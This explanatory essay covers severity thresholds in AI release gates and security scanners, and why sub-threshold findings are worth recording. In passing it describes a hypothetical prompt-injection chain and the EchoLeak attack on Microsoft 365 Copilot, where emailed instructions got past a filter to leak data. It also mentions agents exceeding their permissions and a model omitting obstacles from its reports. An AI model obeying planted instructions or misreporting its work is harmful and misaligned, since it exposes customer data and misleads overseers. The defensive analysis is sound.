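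The main objection to discretion is that the people who decide usually want to release the model. They have spent heavily on it, and competitors may be about to launch. Even honest people can find a borderline result more acceptable when a delay would be expensive. California's attorney general went further in a lawsuit reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, alleging that OpenAI's culture put growth and fast development ahead of safety. No court had ruled on the allegation at that point. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against it, because the company gave up a planned release when no fixed numerical threshold required it to.

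Competition can weaken a fixed limit too. The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. These conditions are useful, especially the public announcement, but they make OpenAI's minimum safeguards depend on those of its least careful serious competitor.

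Shared limits would remove some of that pressure. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI's leaders have proposed common capability limits. Under the proposal, companies would show that they have adequate safeguards before a model exceeds a limit. OpenAI's leaders left enforcement and the role of governments open.

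OpenAI suggests basing the limits on other evaluations together with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity takes little computing power to measure, but its value depends on the text and on how the software divides that text into pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories would struggle to compare their figures and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become better at planning an attack while its perplexity stayed the same, so perplexity alone is a weak basis for a safety limit.

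Outside assessors could check a laboratory's judgement without replacing it with a formula. ITPro reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Deep access should let the assessors notice problems that a published summary would omit. But under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership still makes the release decision, so the assessors' influence depends on whether they can publish unwelcome results in time to affect that decision.

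A laboratory would keep much of the benefit of discretion if it committed to blocking any model that exceeded a limit but could still hold back a model that met it for another reason. It might promise, for instance, not to release an agent unless it can show that the agent breaks its permissions in less than 0.5% of relevant tasks. By the rule of three, that would take about 600 independent test runs with no breach, which is feasible for short tasks. If the limit turned out to be too strict, the laboratory could change it for later models and publish its reasons before testing those models.

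This would have suited GPT-6.1 Astra, because testers can count how often an agent breaks a restriction or gives a false report. It suits biological weapons much less well, because nobody can count how often a model's help leads to a catastrophe, and a capability test measures only part of what an attacker would need. For biological weapons, a laboratory can still commit in advance to treating a threshold as crossed unless its experts agree that it hasn't been.

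## What happens to findings below the threshold?

A release that passes its gate ships with any flaws the team rated too low to block it. How much the team knows about those flaws depends partly on its reporting filter, the setting that controls which findings appear in a report. If the filter hides everything below the threshold, developers have no list of these flaws to fix, and nobody can check later whether the threshold was set at the right level.

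### What scanners report

Promptfoo's *GitHub Action*, the manual for a scanner that checks proposed code changes, lists a setting for the minimum severity to report. The default is medium, so developers who keep it don't see low-severity findings. The manual lists no separate setting for the severity that fails a check, though Promptfoo's *Secure AI code in development*, a product page, advertises "severity-based blocking". A team could also write its own check, because the command-line version can save each finding's severity in a machine-readable format.

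An empty list of findings can mean that the scanner skipped the change. By default, the action skips changes from a fork, which is somebody else's copy of the project, until a maintainer asks for a scan. Promptfoo's *CLI Command* says that an intentionally skipped scan returns an empty list with the reason attached. A gate that checked only the list would let an unscanned change through.

Some tools separate blocking from reporting. Warden, a code reviewer from the software company Sentry, has a setting for each, so a team can make it fail on high findings but report medium ones too. Razin, which scans the "skill" files that tell AI agents how to do particular tasks, can hide findings from its output but still bases the pass or fail on the full scan. Razin's *CI and exit codes* gives an example that displays only medium and high findings but fails on a single low finding.

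Razin's *CLI reference* describes a severity filter that applies to both the screen output and the saved results. If the filter hides low findings but one of them still fails the build, this could confuse a developer, who won't see the finding in either place. Another option shortens the screen output to a summary without removing anything from the saved files, which suits a team that wants a short display and a full record.

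The audit command in npm, which manages the outside packages in JavaScript projects, fails by default if it finds any known vulnerability. Developers can raise the severity level at which it fails, but the report still lists every vulnerability found.

Snyk uses one threshold to decide which vulnerabilities to display and which should fail the scan, so a vulnerability that a company re-rates below the threshold also disappears from the results. Snyk describes the exit code for a successful scan as "no vulnerabilities found", but with a threshold set, it means only that the scan found none at or above that level. The snyk-filter add-on allows separate rules, so a team can display every vulnerability and fail on only some of them.

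Trivy, a scanner for packaged software, can report zero findings at severity levels that its filter has excluded. Trivy's *Filtering* page includes two sample scans of the same package from 2019. One is limited to high and critical findings, and its summary line gives "LOW: 0, MEDIUM: 0". The other uses a different filter and lists 276 low and 83 medium findings. Anyone who read only the first summary would think the package had no minor flaws.

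Trivy's *Others* explains that, by default, Trivy doesn't fail when it finds a problem. To block only on critical findings but still see some less severe ones, *Others* suggests running the scan twice, first to list medium and high findings and then to fail on critical ones, which leaves low findings out of both runs.

### One list under two settings

VaultGuard's *Exit codes*, the manual page for another small scanner, describes the combined approach, in which the scan passes if no findings remain after filtering. To see what difference this makes, suppose the shop tests a new version of its chatbot and finds three medium flaws and five low ones, up from one medium and two low in the previous version. The threshold is set at high, so both versions pass.

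| Who is looking | Combined setting of "high" | Blocks at high, reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| The pipeline | Pass | Pass |
| A developer | No findings | 3 medium and 5 low findings |
| A manager comparing the two versions | 0 before, 0 now | 3 before, 8 now |
| An investigator after a customer complains | Can't tell whether a test had found the flaw | Can look it up |

The separate setting doesn't delay the release. With the combined setting, the manager would think the two versions were equally good, even though one had more than twice as many known flaws as the other.

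### Are Detectify's critical findings counted?

A gate can also miss a finding because it doesn't count findings of that severity. Detectify's *Guardrails* describes a pipeline check that counts high, medium and low findings but not critical ones. If the check works exactly as described, a website whose only finding was critical would pass even at the strictest setting.

How bad this is depends on what "critical" means. Detectify's *Vulnerability Reference* gives five severity levels, from information to critical, based on CVSS version 3.1 scores. In the standard CVSS bands, critical means a score of 9.0 or more, so the check appears to ignore the worst flaws.

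But in March 2026, the documentation described a different scale for the same check. Its top level was high, which Detectify defined as "critical vulnerabilities requiring immediate attention", including flaws that let an attacker run code on the server or get past the login. A check that counted high findings on that scale would have covered the worst flaws.

It isn't clear whether the check itself changed or only its description. Detectify may have added a fifth level that the check doesn't count, or the March documentation may have simplified a scale that already had five. A customer can find out by scanning a test site with a known critical flaw and seeing whether the pipeline fails.

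Other teams could have the same problem when they connect a scanner to another company's gate. GitLab's *Vulnerability severity levels* includes an "unknown" level and warns that other companies' scanners may not follow GitLab's classification. If a gate doesn't recognise a finding's rating, it should block the release or send the finding to a person, since treating it as harmless could let the most serious finding through.

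### How small flaws add up

Even if a team is right to release each low finding, it may be wrong to release all of them. Suppose each flaw has a 1% chance of causing harm, and the flaws are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* flaws causes harm is

1 − 0.99^*n*

| Flaws released | Chance that at least one causes harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |

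If every release adds five flaws below the threshold and nobody fixes the old ones, the product will have 50 after ten releases. Each release will have passed the gate correctly, because the gate's rule doesn't include the total number of flaws.

If one underlying fault causes several of the flaws, they may all do harm together or not at all. The chance of any harm is then lower than in the table, but the harm is greater when it happens. The expected harm is the same if each flaw does as much damage alone as it does alongside the others.

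Snyk's add-on snyk-delta can slow this growth. It compares a scan with an earlier snapshot and fails the build only if it finds new vulnerabilities. Developers can then keep working on a product with many old flaws without adding to them, but somebody still has to fix the old ones.

### Flaws that combine

Low-rated flaws can also do more damage together than separately. Bitdefender's *Severity levels for findings* describes low findings as weaknesses that typically need "a chain of weaknesses to exploit fully". A low rating may therefore depend on the rest of the chain being missing, and would be out of date if another finding supplied it.

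CVSS rates one flaw at a time, but FIRST's guidance also lets an analyst score a chain of flaws. The analyst combines what the attacker needs at the start of the chain with the damage at the end, and lists each flaw and its own score alongside the result.

Suppose the shop's chatbot lets anyone on the internet add a note to a customer's file. This flaw scores 5.3 under CVSS version 3.1 because it changes a little data and reveals nothing. The shop's staff use a separate assistant that reads these notes, obeys any instructions in them and can send customer records outside the company. This second flaw scores 4.9 because only managers are supposed to write notes, so an attacker would seem to need a manager's account.

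Together, the two flaws let a stranger write a note with instructions for the staff assistant to send out every customer record. As a chain, they score 7.5. A gate that blocks only findings rated high or above would let both flaws through when they are scored separately, and would block the chain only if somebody had scored it.

In 2025, researchers at Aim Security described a real chain of this kind, which they called EchoLeak. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an email containing instructions for the assistant, worded to get past the filter for planted instructions. Other gaps let the assistant put private data in a web address that the user's browser would load without a click. Getting past the filter would not have leaked anything if the other protections had held. Microsoft rated the combined flaw critical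 and fixed it.

A team can't check every combination by hand. Eight findings make 28 pairs and fifty make 1,225, and chains of three add many more. A more practical method is to look for findings that give an attacker something another finding requires, such as an account or a place to plant text. This only works if the same person can see both findings, and a filter that reports only findings rated high or above would have hidden both of the shop's.

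### Do minor failures predict serious ones?

A minor finding can also point to a larger defect. Suppose a tester gets the shop's chatbot to reveal how many items another customer ordered. The team rates this as a low-severity privacy breach. It happened because the order tool never checks who is asking, and the same tool supplies names and addresses. The rating covers only the failure the tester saw, but the underlying fault could do much more harm.

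Grouping findings by cause makes repeated low-severity problems easier to notice. Razin can group findings by the rule that produced them, so ten low findings under one rule would stand out. A list sorted by severity would put the same ten at the bottom, mixed in with other low findings.

The idea that minor accidents warn of major ones is much older than AI. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), the American safety writer Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Later research gives the idea some support. Yorio and Moore (2018) studied safety records from more than 25,000 US mining establishments and found that less serious incidents helped predict fatal ones.

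The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, is a good reason for caution. An independent panel chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving personal injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions at its US refineries. Falls and explosions mostly have different causes, so a drop in falls was little evidence that an explosion had become less likely.

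Minor findings are therefore probably most useful as warnings when they share a cause with a serious failure. A small leak of order data is a reason to look for a large one, but the shop can learn almost nothing from a slightly rude reply about whether an attacker could steal its database. This reasoning comes from mines and refineries and may not hold in the same way for language models.

### What a team loses by discarding them

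Keeping sub-threshold findings also lets a team check whether its threshold is too lenient. Suppose the shop blocks releases at high severity and records every finding for a year. Six customers are harmed in that time, and the shop traces each incident to its cause.

| Severity | Findings | What the shop did | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical | 40 | Fixed them before release | 0 |
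| Medium | 80 | Released them | 4 |
| Low | 120 | Released them | 0 |
| No test found the flaw | Unknown | Released it unknowingly | 2 |

About 5% of the medium findings led to an incident. With only four incidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 12%, but this range is still more useful than a guess. If the rate is 5%, the expected-cost rule favours blocking on medium findings when an incident costs more than 20 times as much as a delay. None of the 120 low findings led to an incident, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.5% on their incident rate.

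If the shop had discarded every finding rated below high, it would know only that it had blocked 40 findings and that six customers were harmed. It couldn't tell whether to lower the threshold or write better tests. If it guessed wrong and spent the next year on better tests, those tests could have prevented at most two of six similar incidents.

The blocked findings can't fill this gap because they contain no information about the flaws the shop released. Larger datasets have the same limitation. Pinto could count 26 misses at a CVSS cut-off of 7 only because the data still included flaws that scored below 7.

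Even a complete record underestimates harm if customers don't complain or nobody connects a complaint to a finding. A shop can trace a wrongly paid refund fairly easily, but it may never learn that a customer followed bad advice.

Each record should include the test evidence as well as the rating. If the team later changes its scoring formula, it can re-rate old findings and see which past releases the new gate would have blocked. If it saved only the word "medium", it would have to repeat the tests on old versions, which may no longer be available.

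Findings that developers chose to ignore belong in the record too. Trivy lets developers attach a reason and an expiry date to an ignored finding, but a finding without an expiry date stays ignored indefinitely. Trivy hides ignored findings by default, so a team should display them from time to time and check that the reasons still apply.

### Failures in a system card

Frontier laboratories publish some of their non-blocking findings in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work.

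If system cards included only blocking findings, the card for a released model would list none, because the laboratory would have fixed those problems or held the model back. Disclosing findings below the threshold helps customers as well as researchers. For example, a company that knows an agent leaves things out of its summaries can check the agent's logs instead of trusting the summary.

To judge whether a problem is getting worse, outsiders also need to know how often it happened and in how many tests. Suppose one system card reports omissions in 2% of 1,000 runs, and the next reports 3% of 1,000. That difference could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 runs of each model, the same difference would be fairly strong evidence that the problem had worsened.

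### How much to show, and to whom

The best argument for hiding minor findings is that developers have limited attention. If each of the shop's 200 medium and low findings took five minutes to read, reading them all would take nearly 17 hours. Promptfoo presents its scanner as avoiding alert fatigue, and hiding low findings by default fits that aim.

Developers' limited attention doesn't justify saving fewer findings. A team can save them all, display only the important ones during code review, and ask somebody to examine a random sample of the rest. If the team has 1,000 low-severity findings and a reviewer finds no serious flaws in a random sample of 50, probably fewer than 6% of the 1,000 are serious. If the reviewer finds several, the team should review the other 950 and reconsider how it assigns the low rating.

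Disclosure is a harder problem because attackers can use a list of unfixed flaws. Promptfoo's action posts its findings and suggested fixes as comments on the proposed code change, and anyone can read them unless the project is private. Test records may also contain real customers' details or the exact wording of an attack that still works.

A team can keep those details private and still tell the people who need to know. The shop might tell its customers that the assistant sometimes gives the wrong returns deadline, so they can check it. It has less reason to publish the wording that gets the assistant to reveal someone else's address, at least until it has fixed the leak.

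A company's lawyers may reasonably worry that a record of a flaw would prove the company knew about it before it hurt someone. This gives companies an incentive to choose the combined setting. But deleting the record doesn't fix the flaw, and it removes the evidence that the company had considered the flaw and had a sensible reason to release the model.

### Limits on counts and total scores

A full record also lets a team block a release that has too many minor flaws. Detectify's sample setting allows up to 2 high and 9 medium findings. reptr's *Severity thresholds* describes a similar check with a sample limit for each level: 0 critical findings, 5 high, 10 medium and 20 low. The build fails if any count exceeds its limit.

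In reptr, setting a severity's threshold to zero fails the build on the first finding at that severity, while in Detectify a zero turns the check off. A team that copied its settings from reptr to Detectify could therefore disable its strictest rule.

The accumulation formula gives one way to choose a limit. If the shop will accept a 5% chance that at least one low finding causes harm, it can release five findings that each have a 1% chance of causing harm, or 51 that each have a 0.1% chance. The right limit therefore depends on how often low findings cause harm, which the shop can estimate only if it has kept its old low findings.

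Counts also depend on what the team treats as one finding. Suppose the chatbot reveals the name of an internal tool in response to 12 different prompts. If every prompt counts separately, a team that doubles its tests might double its findings even though the product is no worse, and developers would have a reason to test less. Counting the 12 as one flaw avoids this, but someone then has to decide which failures share a cause.

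A total score combines findings of different severities. Razin gives each scan a score from 0 to 100 and can fail a build that reaches a chosen limit. Suppose the shop gives 1 point to a low finding, 3 to a medium and 10 to a high, and blocks a release at 20 points. The new chatbot's three medium and five low findings add up to 14, so it passes. With two more medium findings, it would reach 20 and fail.

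Under reptr's sample limits, a product could have 10 medium and 20 low findings and still pass. On the shop's scale that is 50 points, two and a half times its limit. The total score is better at catching a product with many flaws at several levels. But a single high finding scores only 10 points and would pass, so the shop still needs its severity threshold. Razin lets a team use both and fails the build if either limit is reached.

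The shop would also have to justify its point values. Its scale treats ten low findings as equal to one high finding, which makes sense only if the ten together are expected to do about as much harm as the one. Developers can also get below the limit by fixing whatever is quickest. If three low findings take an hour to fix and one medium finding takes a week, they will probably fix the low ones, even if the medium one is more likely to hurt a customer.

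An early warning can give developers time to choose more carefully. dbt's *severity, error_if, and warn_if*, a manual page for a data-testing tool, suggests that one duplicate record might count as a warning and ten as an error. The shop could likewise warn its developers at 10 points and block the release at 20, so that they can start slow repairs before release day.
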